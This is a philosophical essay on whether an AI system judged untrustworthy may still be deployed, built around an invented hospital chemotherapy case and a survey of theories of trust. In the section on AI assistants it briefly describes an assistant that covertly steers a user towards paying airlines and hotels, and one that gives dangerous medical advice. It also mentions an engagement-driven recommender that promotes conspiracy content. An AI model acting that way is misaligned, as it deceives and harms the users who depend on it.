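# Whether it can be permissible to deploy an AI system that is not trustworthy

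## What is being asked when an untrustworthy AI system is considered for deployment?

"Trustworthy AI" is the phrase that governments, companies and academics commonly use for artificial intelligence that deserves the trust people place in it. Much of the writing about it concerns how to build and check such systems. But somebody may still want to use a system that falls short, perhaps because it is useful or because the thing it would replace is worse. Judging the system untrustworthy is different from judging that a person or organisation acts wrongly towards others by deploying it. Whether the first judgement settles the second is a question for moral philosophy, and it draws on the philosophy of trust and the ethics of exposing others to risk.

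### A hospital and two error rates

Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, imagine a cancer specialist and a medical AI system that disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. The doctor thinks she is, and the system's output is that she is not. The doctor has judged 950 of every 1,000 such cases correctly, and the system 990 (the figures are illustrative). Rathkopf and Heinrichs ask which verdict is better supported. They argue that the track records alone cannot settle this, because a machine is prone to "strange errors", mistakes of a kind that no competent person would make.

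Their example is about what to believe. It becomes an example about what to do if a hospital network has to choose who, or what, will make these judgements from now on. The rest of the case is invented. The network has 100,000 patients. At the rates above its doctors would misjudge 5,000 of them and the system 1,000. Of those 1,000, a doctor would have judged 200 correctly. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

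| | System right | System wrong | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 94,800 | 200 | 95,000 |
| Doctor wrong | 4,200 | 800 | 5,000 |
| All patients | 99,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

If the hospital switches to the system, a net 4,000 fewer patients get the wrong answer. The switch spares 4,200 patients a wrong answer but gives one to 200 others who would otherwise have gotten the right one. Another 800 get the wrong answer either way. Both kinds of mistake are serious, because a patient either goes without a treatment that could have helped her or goes through a punishing one that could not.

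A hospital could use both the doctor and the system and look harder wherever they disagree. On a yes-or-no judgement, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 4,400 cases. The system is right in 4,200 of these, about 95 per cent, and the doctor is right in the other 200. Always siding with the doctor would result in 5,000 errors again, and always siding with the system would result in 1,000, including those 200. To make fewer than 1,000 errors, the hospital would need some way of telling the 200 cases apart from the 4,200.

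Suppose the hospital's engineers cannot predict which patients the system will misjudge or explain its mistakes afterwards. A review board has therefore declared the system untrustworthy for the task, though it accepts every figure in the error table. May the hospital still deploy the system?

### The terms of the question

Deployment means using an AI system where its outputs or actions affect people, whether by releasing it to the public or running it inside an organisation. A hospital deploys a system when it starts using the outputs to decide who gets chemotherapy. Running the system on old records to see how it would have performed is only a test.

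Relying on a person or thing means acting on the assumption that they will do something, whatever one feels about it. A commuter who leaves home at 8:10 because the bus comes at 8:15 is relying on the bus.

Trust is reliance plus something more, and philosophers disagree about what that is. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the debate, call it the "extra factor" and report that it often takes the form of goodwill, commitment or responsibility. The difference shows in how people react when things go wrong. It would be odd to demand an apology from a car that will not start, but a friend who gives away a secret has betrayed someone and owes an apology. In this fuller sense, a patient trusts her doctor when she counts on him to act in her interest and would feel wronged, not just unlucky, if he did not.

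Trustworthiness is the property of deserving trust for a given task. Trust is an attitude of the one who gives it, so either can occur without the other. Durán and Pozzi's example is Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than twenty years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, though she did not deserve it. Conversely, prejudice about someone's sex or race can lead listeners to doubt a trustworthy witness. A survey showing that patients like the hospital's new system would therefore give the review board little evidence about whether they should.

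A standard of trust is a condition that a system must meet to count as trustworthy for a task. It may come from a philosopher's theory or an official document. One example would be a rule that diagnostic software must give the doctor a reason for each recommendation.

In ethics, an act is permissible if it is not morally wrong, all things considered. For example, a surgeon may cut into a patient who needs an operation and has agreed to it, although cutting people open is normally a grave wrong. A pro tanto reason counts for or against an act but can be outweighed. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch has a reason to keep walking past a road accident, but a much stronger reason to stop and help.

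### Judging a system and judging an act

Trust has three parts, which Durán and Pozzi express as "x trusts y to do z." The task matters as much as who trusts whom. People trust a physician to prescribe medicine but not to fix their brakes. Trustworthiness also depends on the task, so the claim that a system is untrustworthy is incomplete unless it names one. The hospital's system might deserve trust for adults with common tumours but not for children with rare ones, and it might deserve none as a source of legal advice.

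Whether a deployment is permissible depends on who deploys the system, whom it affects, and usually what else the deployer could have done. Suppose the hospital's system, with the same error table, is used in two cities. In one, there are plenty of oncologists, but the management replaces them with the system to save money and does not tell the patients. In the other, there is a single oncologist and a four-month queue; the clinic offers the system to people in the queue, explains its record, and lets anyone refuse and wait. Whatever the verdict on each, these are separate acts to judge, even though the system is the same. A review board that examined only the model would write the same report for both.

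Deploying a trustworthy system can also be wrong. A hospital would wrong patients if it used even an excellent diagnostic tool on them after they had expressly refused it. So trustworthiness is not enough to make a deployment permissible, but whether it is necessary remains an open question.

The difference between systems and acts does not answer that question by itself, because a feature of a thing can settle, or very nearly settle, what people may do with it. "Poisonous" describes a mushroom rather than an act, but serving a poisonous mushroom to guests is still wrong. Anyone who thinks untrustworthiness works the same way can accept everything in the last three paragraphs. The distinction shows that a conclusion about what the hospital may do does not follow from a claim about the system without a further reason.

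### The rule that only trustworthy systems should be deployed

Rathkopf and Heinrichs describe it as a common thought that responsible use of AI means deploying only systems judged trustworthy, though they go on to argue that trustworthiness is the wrong idea to build an ethics of AI around. They attribute the idea's influence largely to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, written for the Commission by a panel of outside experts, the High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. *Keep Trusting*, a paper on trust in artificial systems, describes the European Union's proposed AI Act as "preceded and inspired by" the guidelines.

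According to the expert group, trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The group then lists seven requirements that systems should meet before anyone deems them trustworthy:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety, which includes accuracy and a fallback plan
- respect for privacy and careful handling of data
- transparency
- fairness, which includes avoiding discrimination and making room for diversity
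- benefit to society and the environment
- accountability, which includes audits and redress for people whom a system has harmed

The requirements came with an assessment list. After a trial period that ended in December 2019, the group turned the list into a self-assessment checklist for organisations that develop or deploy AI, and published it in July 2020.

These are conditions for calling a system trustworthy. The claim that a system must not be deployed unless it meets them is separate and much stronger, even if readers infer the second from the first without noticing.

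Rathkopf and Heinrichs also point out that the guidelines neither define trustworthiness nor argue for making it the central idea. They largely excuse this because the expert group was writing practical advice, much of which can stand without the concept, not a philosophical treatise. Their second complaint, that the group never settles what is supposed to be trustworthy, has more bearing on the hospital. In one passage, the group extends trust beyond the technology's "inherent properties" to the "socio-technical systems" around it, meaning the people, organisations and rules through which the technology operates. Rathkopf and Heinrichs reply that trusting a prison system is not the same as trusting a prisoner. Academics whose comments on the guidelines appear in AlgorithmWatch's *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework* similarly asked whether the AI, the people behind it, or some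 combination is meant to be trustworthy, and what the word adds to "reliable" or "ethical".

The seven requirements support the complaint, since they include both accuracy, which is a feature of a model, and redress, which a hospital, an insurer or a court provides. If the hospital network opened a complaints office and set aside money for injured patients, it would come closer to meeting the expert group's list without changing the software, and the 200 patients would still get the wrong answer. If trustworthiness also covers institutions, then calling a system "untrustworthy" is already partly a judgment of the deployer, and it is less surprising that this should bear on what the deployer may do. Rathkopf and Heinrichs apply the word only to the technology. Their usage makes the question about deployment harder but also clearer, because the description of the software no longer includes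 the hospital's conduct.

This looseness is common beyond the European text. Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, reviewed roughly 100 guidelines and similar documents and found no single principle that all of them tie to trustworthiness. They often mention transparency, safety, fairness, privacy and the public interest, so the word could come to cover everything that anyone considers good. The documents rarely discuss what to do when two of these goods conflict, as transparency and privacy can. On her reading, they also tend to treat a lack of trust as an obstacle to gaining the benefits of AI. Guidelines written with that aim have little reason to address what people may do with a system that remains untrustworthy.

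Because "trustworthy" is used loosely, the hospital's software could meet one standard of trustworthiness and fail another. Reinhardt found health-sector guidance that counts a system's success rate towards its trustworthiness, and by that standard the system's 99 per cent looks very good. But IBM ties trust to the ability to explain one's reasoning, and the hospital's engineers cannot explain the system's mistakes. The hospital cannot follow or break a rule to deploy only trustworthy systems until somebody says which standard the rule refers to.

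### Three possible answers

Suppose the standard is fixed and the system fails it. There are three positions on what follows for the hospital.

One view is that failing the standard for trustworthiness always rules out deployment. The hospital must then keep its doctors and accept the 5,000 errors, at least until the engineers have brought the system up to standard. Someone who holds this view can still think the 4,000 extra mistakes matter, but they treat the standard as a requirement that no benefit can outweigh. How strict the view is in practice depends entirely on how demanding the standard is, since an easy standard would exclude very few systems and a sufficiently demanding one would exclude them all.

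One can also hold that failing a standard of trust never affects whether a system may be deployed. On this view, the hospital should consider how many mistakes the system makes, who suffers them, what the patients have agreed to and what alternatives are available. Beyond these facts, the system's untrustworthiness gives the hospital no additional reason not to deploy it. Deployment may still be badly wrong, for example because the hospital hid the error rate or because a better system was available at the same price, but not because the system failed a standard of trust.

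The remaining position is that a system's failure to be trustworthy is a pro tanto reason against deploying it, which means that other reasons can outweigh it, as they can outweigh a promise to meet a friend for lunch. The hospital would then need to justify deployment, and the obvious justification is that 4,000 fewer patients would be misjudged. Anyone who holds this position has to explain why the failure is a reason against deployment at all, how strong a reason it is, and what kinds of consideration can outweigh it. An outweighed reason can also still create obligations. Someone who misses the lunch to help at an accident should still call the friend, and a hospital that deploys the system might owe its patients a warning about the kind of mistake they could suffer.

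Two cases distinguish the three positions. In the first, the hospital chooses between two systems that have identical error tables and differ only in that one meets the standard. If failing the standard never bears on deployment, the hospital may choose either system, but on the other two views it should choose the one that passes. The second case is the original choice, in which the failing system makes a fifth as many mistakes as the doctors. If failure always rules out deployment, the hospital may not use the system, however few mistakes it makes. If failure can be outweighed, the hospital has to weigh it against the lower error rate.

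The answer also doesn't have to be the same for every standard. A person could consistently think that accuracy below some minimum always forbids deployment, that a missing explanation counts against deployment but can be outweighed, and that a lack of goodwill doesn't matter at all, just as it doesn't matter in a thermometer.

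## On which accounts of trustworthiness do AI systems fail?

An AI system can fail a standard of trustworthiness in two ways. In a category failure, the system is not the kind of thing that people can trust or that could betray them. In a performance failure, it behaves badly, errs too easily or pursues the wrong ends. A thermometer has a category failure under any standard that requires honesty, because it can neither lie nor tell the truth, though its readings may be perfect. A thermometer that always reads five degrees too high has a performance failure. If a hospital's review board calls an AI system untrustworthy without saying which kind of failure it means, patients cannot tell whether they have reason to worry.

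### Goodwill, interests and commitments

Many accounts of trustworthiness start from trust between people. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, summarise Annette Baier's influential view that a trustworthy person doesn't just keep her commitments, as a reliable person does, but keeps them out of goodwill towards whoever is counting on her. Karen Jones added that a trustworthy person must be moved to act by the very thought that someone is counting on her. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, uses an example from Nancy Potter to show how much motives matter. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him to behave, but if he stopped, he would disappoint them and could hardly betray them, since they never credited him with goodwill.

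The hospital's system fails Baier's and Jones's accounts because it has no attitude towards patients and cannot be moved by the thought that a patient is counting on it. It fails because of the kind of thing it is, so it would still fail if the engineers halved its error rate.

On Russell Hardin's account, people are trustworthy when their own interests encapsulate the interests of those who trust them, usually because they want the relationship to continue. A garage owner who hopes for a family's custom over the next twenty years has a selfish reason to fix their brakes properly, and needs no warm feelings towards them. The hospital's software has no interests that could include a patient's, so this too is a category failure. The company that sold the software is a candidate for trust, because it does have interests and may want the hospital to renew the contract.

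Katherine Hawley's account requires even less. On this view, a trustworthy person avoids unfulfilled commitments by being cautious about making commitments and diligent in keeping them, whatever her motives. In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) retell Hawley's example of John, who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His colleagues may come to rely on the sandwiches, but they have no right to feel betrayed if he arrives one morning without any, because he never committed to feeding them.

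Software does not literally commit itself to anything either. Simion and Kelp consider whether a designer's intentions could stand in for commitments, so that a cancer-detection system counts as committed to finding tumours because its designers meant it to find them. They reject the idea because a badly designed system could then keep all its commitments and still be useless, for example if its designers forgot about the most common tumours or deliberately made the program crash whenever it encountered one. On Hawley's account, something could also be trustworthy by committing to very little. Simion and Kelp point out that a self-driving car that never accepts a destination would break no commitments, but nobody would call it trustworthy.

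### Ryan's argument that nobody can trust AI

Ryan argues that narrow AI systems, meaning those built for specific tasks, cannot be objects of trust at all. He breaks trust down into five conditions. When one person trusts another to do something, she is confident that the other will do it, believes the other is competent to do it, and is vulnerable if it does not happen. The other person could also betray her, and she credits that person with a suitable motive. AI systems can meet the first three conditions. A passenger in a self-driving car may be confident that it will get her home, may be right about its competence, and is vulnerable if it fails. But Ryan thinks AI systems can never meet the conditions of betrayal and motive.

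Ryan then divides theories of trust into three families. Rational theories treat trust as a prediction based on past behaviour, regardless of motives. AI systems can meet this standard, but so can Potter's employer, and Ryan concludes that these theories describe reliance rather than trust. Affective theories, such as Baier's and Jones's, require the trusted party to care. Normative theories require the trusted party to do what it ought to do and to be a fit subject of blame when it does not. Ryan holds that AI systems cannot care or be fit subjects of blame, so they fail on both affective and normative theories.

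One of his examples comes from Tavani, who imagines a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to hospital, and the robot refuses to drive through a red light. Tavani feels let down but admits it would be unfair to say the robot betrayed him, since its software left it no other choice.

Ryan also has a practical worry that calling a machine trustworthy may make it easier for its makers to blame it when something goes wrong. A car company, for example, could deny responsibility for a crash by saying that the car makes its own decisions. Ryan does not conclude that people should distrust AI. They may rely on it, though his argument does not settle how much.

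In *Misplaced Trust and Distrust*, Starke and Ienca describe a fierce debate in medical ethics over this charge of "category error". Al objects to Ryan's position in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, noting that some people do experience trust in AI and that people also trust animals and institutions. Ryan can grant that the experience is real and call it misplaced trust. Institutions are also an imperfect comparison, because they contain people who can make commitments and answer for them. Ryan accepts that a shopper can trust eBay as a company while only relying on its algorithms. Animals are a harder case for him. He says a dog that tears up the sofa merely disappoints its owner, but dogs do seem to have attachments, which software lacks.

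*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling et al., 2024) argues that trust can apply to AI systems even though they lack the motives and commitments of moral agents. AI systems are complex, opaque and increasingly autonomous, so their behaviour is uncertain, and the paper treats uncertainty as a central feature of trust. But uncertainty does not seem sufficient for trust. The weather is also uncertain, and people who plan around a forecast are not trusting the weather.

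Kelp and Simion appeal to ordinary speech, in which people say they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust their neighbour's old wreck. If we can trust only what is capable of betraying us, these people are mistaken, and Ryan's side must explain why the mistake is so common. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, suggests resolving this by accepting two kinds of trust: interpersonal trust, which the trusted person can betray, and object trust, which we place in things such as parachutes and cars that can disappoint us but not betray us.

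Pritchard thinks that generative AI, which produces text or images after training on enormous datasets, fails both. His test for interpersonal trust is deliberately modest. An informant must at least present what she believes to be true. Liars fail this test, and so does a creationist who teaches evolution well without believing it. Pritchard argues that generative AI only mimics human thought and does not understand its own output, so it can neither believe nor disbelieve that output and is no more a candidate for interpersonal trust than a thermometer is.

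Pritchard acknowledges that some researchers disagree about whether these systems understand anything. But even if the dissenters were right, patients would learn nothing new about how often a system is wrong. The other category failures don't tell them this either. A diagnostic system lacks goodwill whether it misjudges half its patients or none of them. Since every current AI system fails these accounts, failing them does not distinguish dangerous systems from harmless ones.

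When something unforeseen happens, a patient can hope that a doctor who cares about her will notice and respond sensibly. Software does not care about her, so she needs some other reason for confidence in it, such as thorough testing or a doctor who is still paying attention.

### Obligations that come from a function

Simion and Kelp draw the opposite lesson from the same facts. People ask whether a particular self-driving car is trustworthy, and the answer is sometimes yes and sometimes no. If a theory makes the answer always no because cars lack goodwill, they blame the theory for being too centred on human beings. They are also dissatisfied with official lists of requirements, such as the European expert group's seven, because a list does not explain why anything is on it. Their own account builds up in steps:

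1. To be trustworthy for a task is to be disposed to meet one's obligations to do it.
2. Anything with a function is subject to norms. A heart ought to pump blood, and a heart that does not is malfunctioning, although it has no mind and made no promises.
3. An artefact can have a design function, which comes from its designer's intentions. It can also have an etiological function, which comes from a history of success. Knives have the etiological function of cutting because earlier knives cut things, this was useful, and that is partly why people still have knives.
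4. When the two functions conflict, the etiological one takes priority. A cancer-detection system that its designers built to ignore simple tumours works as designed but fails its obligations, because finding tumours is the reason such systems continue to exist.
5. A system is maximally trustworthy for a task if its disposition to meet these obligations is as strong as possible. The closer it comes to that, the more trustworthy it is.

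Whether it is correct to call a system trustworthy, without further qualification, depends on the context of the conversation. The context determines which tasks matter and how trustworthy the system must be for those tasks. A patient and a hospital's financial backers might reasonably use different thresholds.

The account also explains why some requirements apply to some systems and not others. Simion and Kelp think a credit-scoring system probably has an obligation to be explainable, because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their scores. They think a complicated medical diagnosis is different, because patients would understand little of it even with an explanation. If they are right, the engineers' inability to explain the hospital system's mistakes to patients would matter little. On this account a system can fail only in its performance, and the hospital system judges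 eligibility for chemotherapy correctly more often than the doctors do, so a board that demanded only what it demands of doctors would have to pass it.

Four philosophers criticised the account in a symposium, and Kelp and Simion replied to all of them. J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup raised the most damaging objection, which is that harmful systems can count as trustworthy on this account. The function of YouTube's recommendation system is to keep people watching, and it may do this by recommending conspiracy theories. If it fulfils that function perfectly, it counts as perfectly trustworthy. Carter considers limiting the account to systems whose function is to represent the world accurately, such as those that detect tumours. But then AlphaCode, which writes computer programs, could not count as trustworthy either. Nyrup compares two recommendation systems, one designed to reduce political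 polarisation, which it does only slightly, and another designed only to keep users engaged. The second is more harmful but fulfils all its functions, while the first does not, so the account wrongly ranks the second as more trustworthy.

Kelp and Simion accept that YouTube's recommendation system is trustworthy at keeping people watching, though not at preventing conspiracy theories. They compare it to a gang member who promptly carries out the killings that his boss orders, and who they say is a trustworthy gang member however abhorrent his conduct. On their view, moral norms govern whether and how people should use the system, but not how trustworthy it is.

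Nyrup would instead derive a system's obligations from the norms that ought to govern its role in a social practice such as medical diagnosis. Kelp and Simion object that machines have also taken over human roles in factories, and that nobody thinks moral norms apply to those machines.

Their reply is consistent, but it separates trustworthiness from the interests of the person who trusts. A viewer who learns that the recommendation system is trustworthy has learned that it is good at holding her attention. The reply also implies that untrustworthiness can hurt people, as it does in a cancer detector, or save lives, as it may in a hit man.

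The other two critics question whether functions can produce obligations of the right sort. Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, imagines a bioengineer who creates a human being whose mind is set on navigating vehicles and whose skill at this keeps her alive. She has no obligation to navigate, and Choi asks why a satellite navigation system should have one. Kelp and Simion answer that a function creates an obligation only when the thing is working normally in normal conditions, so a navigation device that nobody installs violates no obligation. This answer limits when the obligations apply but does not explain where they come from. Presumably Kelp and Simion would appeal to the example of the heart, which "ought" to pump blood in the sense that it is defective if it does not. That sense of "ought" is enough for comparing devices.

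It seems too thin for betrayal, though, and Fei Song objects that the account has the implausible implication that AI systems can betray people. Kelp and Simion are not sure that this is implausible. John's colleagues could predict the sandwiches but had no claim to them, whereas a function creates norms that entitle users to expect something of a device. But if violating those norms only makes the device faulty, its users have grounds for complaint even though the device has not wronged them.

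On Song's account, trust applies to the whole network of people and machines, as long as the people have goodwill and the machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion reply that a network can treat a group unjustly even when every part of it meets those conditions.

Choi also argues that a device that does more than it is obliged to should count as more trustworthy. Kelp and Simion compare two nurseries with identical records, one of which gives the children a sticker every Friday. Parents might prefer that one, but not because they trust it more.

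### Pritchard's case that generative AI is reliable but unsafe

Pritchard's argument about object trust concerns performance. He accepts that generative AI is reliable, in the sense that its answers are very probably accurate, but argues that it is untrustworthy as a source of information because it lacks modal safety. An outcome is modally safe if it could not easily have failed to occur. Someone watching television in a penthouse is safe from a fatal fall, but someone hanging from the balcony by his hands is not, even if he has a strong grip and will in fact climb back up.

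A system can be very likely to succeed without being modally safe, because it could still easily have failed. Pritchard describes a parachute that opens 99 per cent of the time but nearly fails on every jump because of a design flaw. He thinks nobody should trust it, even though it is reliable. The same distinction applies to knowledge. Someone who concludes from the enormous odds against winning that her lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right. But according to Pritchard, she does not know it, because she would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen slightly differently. If she reads the result in a respected newspaper, she does know, because newspapers take great care to print the right numbers.

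Pritchard then argues that generative AI is like the flawed parachute. Chatbots sometimes hallucinate, fabricating information and even sources, and they usually retract a falsehood as soon as a user points it out. Pritchard attributes these errors to "epistemic indifference", a phrase he borrows from Johan Fredrikzon. He takes the quick retraction as a sign that the chatbot was neither confused, since it would then have been trying to get the answer right, nor deceitful, since it would then have maintained the falsehood. On his account, the system usually gives true answers because it was trained to imitate experts, but it does not aim at truth, so it also readily gives false answers, including where people would not expect them. He adds that image-describing systems can describe one picture correctly and fail completely on another that looks identical to the human eye.

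If a source could easily be wrong, relying on its word alone is inappropriate and cannot produce knowledge. People can still gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they check its output against independent evidence, and Pritchard does not say that they should stop using it.

The parachute example supports Pritchard's argument less than it first appears to. A 1 per cent chance of death on every jump is high enough that a sensible person would refuse the parachute on probability alone, whether or not the other 99 jumps were close calls. A reserve parachute also improves the odds, although Pritchard says that skydivers carry one for safety and not because the main one is unreliable. If each parachute fails once in 100 jumps, independently of the other, both will fail together about once in 10,000 jumps.

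A fairer comparison would hold the odds fixed. Suppose two batches of parachutes each open on 99 jumps out of 100. In the first, one parachute in a hundred has a torn cord and the rest are sound. In the second, the parachutes that open only just do so. Someone who picks at random runs the same risk with either batch. But an inspector can find and remove the torn cords, whereas a slightly colder day might stop the entire second batch from opening. So close calls should matter even to someone who cares only about probabilities, because they are evidence that the success rate might not last.

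The step from hallucination to fragility also needs more support. Indifference to the truth makes a source unsafe only if its mechanism also fails to track the facts. Pritchard himself likens generative AI to a thermometer, which is completely indifferent to the truth. But a good thermometer could not easily be wrong, because its mechanism ties the reading to the temperature. A quick retraction is not strong evidence of indifference either, since an honest person who misremembered a date would also retract it immediately.

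The image example is better evidence, because a tiny change in the input does change the answer. But the study Pritchard cites for it is from 2019 and predates the systems he is writing about.

He gives no error rates for any system, and hallucinations by themselves show only that some answers are false, not that the true ones could easily have been false. Researchers could test this by asking the same question in many wordings and counting how often the answer changes. A chatbot might answer consistently about the capital of France but not about an obscure court case. If so, "generative AI is unsafe" is too broad, and the claim has to be made separately for each kind of question. The argument also doesn't automatically apply to the hospital's system, which gives yes-or-no judgements on medical records and may not be generative.

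### Strange errors and equal error rates

Rathkopf and Heinrichs reach a related worry by looking at the mistakes AI systems make. They define a strange error as one that results from a change in the input that people would not notice or would think irrelevant, and that would strike people as radically wrong if they knew the right answer. In a well-known example, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked nearly the same, and an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence. Such errors can also occur with pictures that nobody has altered. The ImageNet-A collection consists of images that people selected because they produce radical errors.

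The philosopher Paul Humphreys illustrated the problem with the example of a man called Roger, who looks at photographs and says which ones show cubes. He is nearly always right, so anyone watching would conclude that he knows what a cube is. Then one day he calls a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys suggests that such a mistake would undermine people's confidence that Roger's beliefs about cubes are well justified, including the many correct ones.

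Two systems with equal error rates can deserve different degrees of confidence, depending on which mistakes they make. Suppose Roger has a colleague, Ruth, who makes as many mistakes as he does, but only on blurred photographs of boxes that are not quite cubes. Her supervisor can set the blurred photographs aside for a second look and expect her to do well with clear ones she has not seen before. Roger could get any photograph wrong, and a good record on old photographs is weaker evidence of how he will do on new ones. Ruth's mistakes are also near misses, which matters if the harm a mistake does depends on how far off it is.

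Still, a system that makes stranger errors does not always do more harm. Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubt that a yes-or-no judgement can be radically wrong, since there are only two possible answers. Their medical example is a system that chooses among hundreds of neurological diseases and diagnoses meningitis in a patient with a brain tumour. The hospital's system cannot make that sort of mistake. It can still give the wrong answer in a case any oncologist would find simple, and that may be how some of the 200 patients are harmed. But wrongly going without chemotherapy harms a patient just as much when her case is difficult.

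Rathkopf and Heinrichs also discuss a rule, based on a suggestion by Humphreys, that would limit strangeness directly. Scientists would agree on a measure of how dissimilar two answers are and set a maximum distance, δ. A model would be acceptable only if no input could produce an output further than δ from the truth. They argue that no amount of testing can prove that a model meets this condition, and that the rule would exclude accurate but strange models in favour of less accurate ones that make familiar mistakes. If the hospital rejected its system for one that was 96 per cent accurate and never strange, it would misjudge 3,000 more patients.

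### Trusting without checking, and trusting the developer

C. Thi Nguyen argues that to trust something is to stop questioning it, and that we can trust objects as well as people in this way. A climber who trusts her rope forgets about it and thinks about her next move. Many ropes deserve this attitude, so an AI system that does not deserve it fails because of how it performs, not because it is an object.

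Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that nobody involved in deploying or regulating AI has a right to stop asking questions about it, least of all about systems that sort people into categories and can entrench existing prejudices. They conclude that aiming for trustworthy AI is incoherent if trust is interpersonal, since AI systems are the wrong kind of thing to trust in that way, and irresponsible if trust means no longer asking questions.

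The second half of the dilemma holds for the hospital's managers, who ought to keep watching the error table, but it is less clear that it holds for everyone. Rathkopf and Heinrichs accept that most people should be able to ignore how AI is regulated, as long as the regulation is good.

Manzini and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, write about AI assistants that plan and carry out tasks for a user, such as organising a party. They propose that trust in an assistant is justified if it is capable of doing what it is supposed to do and is aligned with the user's values and interests. This requires developers who are competent to build such an assistant and have the motives and commitments to align it with its users.

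An AI system that is competent but misaligned is a familiar danger. A user may think of her assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit her, when its developer designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay for it. Misalignment can also be accidental. An assistant that learned medicine from a forum where amateurs discuss their symptoms may give convincing but dangerous advice.

These are performance failures, and the alignment requirement handles the case that was a problem for the function account. A recommendation system that keeps people watching against their own interests is competent but not aligned, so it is not trustworthy. A complication is that whether the assistant is trustworthy then depends partly on the company behind it, as it does under the European guidelines. The proposal also considers only users, so an assistant perfectly aligned with a fraudster would meet the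 alignment requirement even though that alignment would make his victims worse off.

The accounts differ widely in how much a failure reveals about the likelihood of harm:

| Account | What it requires | Kind of failure | What failure indicates about the likelihood of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | Keeping commitments out of care for the person who is counting on one | Category | Almost nothing, since accurate and inaccurate systems fail alike |
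| Encapsulated interest | Having interests that include those of the person who trusts | Category | Almost nothing |
| Commitment | Leaving no commitment unfulfilled | Category, or performance if designers' intentions count as commitments | Almost nothing as a category failure; otherwise, only that the system departs from its design |
| Normative trust | Doing what one ought and being a fit subject of blame | Category | Almost nothing, though someone else will have to answer for any harm |
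| Sincere belief | Presenting only what one believes to be true | Category | Almost nothing |
| Function | A strong disposition to meet the obligations that come from a function | Performance | Much, if the function serves the people affected; if it works against them, failure may even reduce harm |
| Modal safety | Success that could not easily have been failure | Performance | Little about the present error rate, more about whether it will last when conditions change |
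| Limited strangeness | No mistakes beyond a set distance from the truth | Performance | Little about how many mistakes to expect, more about how severe and how hard to foresee they may be |
| Unquestioning attitude | Being fit for use without further checks | Performance | Harm is more likely if people stop checking |
| Competence and alignment | Ability to do the task, and alignment with the user's values and interests | Performance | Much about harm to users, little about harm to others |

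## Does failing a standard of trust make deployment wrong?

The case against deploying an untrustworthy system often has only two steps:

1. The system is untrustworthy for a certain task.
2. Therefore, it is impermissible to deploy the system for that task.

The first step is a claim about a system, and the conclusion is that an act is wrong, so the argument needs a premise that connects them. The simplest is that deploying a system for a task is always impermissible if the system is untrustworthy for that task. This makes the argument valid, but anyone who doubts the conclusion will doubt this premise too. The premise is also false if it is ever permissible to put an untrustworthy person or thing to work.

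### Untrustworthy people who do good work

Pritchard describes a tax adviser who is careless, but whose boss regularly audits his work. A client who knows this has good reason to rely on him for her tax return, although she doesn't trust him and shouldn't. The firm doesn't seem to wrong its clients by giving him their files either, as long as the audits work. His carelessness is the reason for auditing him, but it doesn't make employing him wrong.

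One could reasonably reply that the firm is offering its clients an adviser together with an audit, and that the combination is trustworthy. But anyone who says this accepts that whether the adviser is trustworthy does not by itself settle what the firm may do with him.

A second example, quoted in Carter and Nickel's *On Testimony and Transmission*, comes from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. Stella teaches fourth grade and believes in creationism on faith. She admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against this belief, and she thinks teachers have a duty to present what the evidence best supports. So she prepares careful notes from reliable books and teaches the children that humans evolved. Lackey uses the case to argue that pupils can learn something from a teacher who does not know it herself. Stella fails Pritchard's test for a trustworthy informant, but he says that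 her pupils "can and should rely" on her lessons. If he is right, a school does not wrong the children by keeping her in the classroom.

Robert Audi has objected that Stella's word is unsafe if she would teach anything the school required, because the children could then easily have learned something false. On his view, they would not gain knowledge from her word alone. The objection is fair against a teacher who follows every order, but Lackey's Stella follows the evidence. A head teacher should care a great deal about which kind of teacher she has hired, and that difference does not depend on whether the teacher believes in evolution.

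Each of these people also has someone more dependable behind them. The tax adviser has his boss, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* point out, the biologists who wrote Stella's books presumably know what she does not. Perhaps reliance is proper only when it traces back to someone sincere. Carter and Nickel challenge this idea with a case in which a religious foundation funds three devout physicists. One of them observes a particle whose existence conflicts with their faith, the other two repeat the experiment and recommend the paper for publication, and Stella teaches the result. None of the four believes it. The pupils still seem right to rely on the lesson, because the experiment was sound and others replicated it. The case shows that nobody in the chain has to believe the result, though the physicists still have to report their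 data honestly.

The boss at the tax firm can recognise a bad tax return, but nobody at the hospital can pick out the 200 patients whom the system misjudges but a doctor would judge correctly. The hospital relies on the system because of its measured results, much as a nurse relies on a thermometer because it has given correct readings. Thermometers fail every standard of trust that requires goodwill, commitments or sincere belief. Using one to take a patient's temperature is still permissible, so failing a standard of trust does not by itself make deployment wrong.

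### Trustworthy systems that people should not use

Some systems are trustworthy for a task that nobody should carry out. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) discusses AI that selects targets for weapons. We may learn nothing about such a system's moral characteristics from how reliably it hits its targets, since the ethics and law of war sometimes require soldiers to hold their fire. A peacekeeping force could find a highly lethal drone deeply untrustworthy, while an army fighting an enemy of similar strength could trust the same drone because it kills reliably. If that army sent the drone to kill the inhabitants of a village, the drone would do exactly what its operators rely on it to do, and its accuracy would make the deployment worse.

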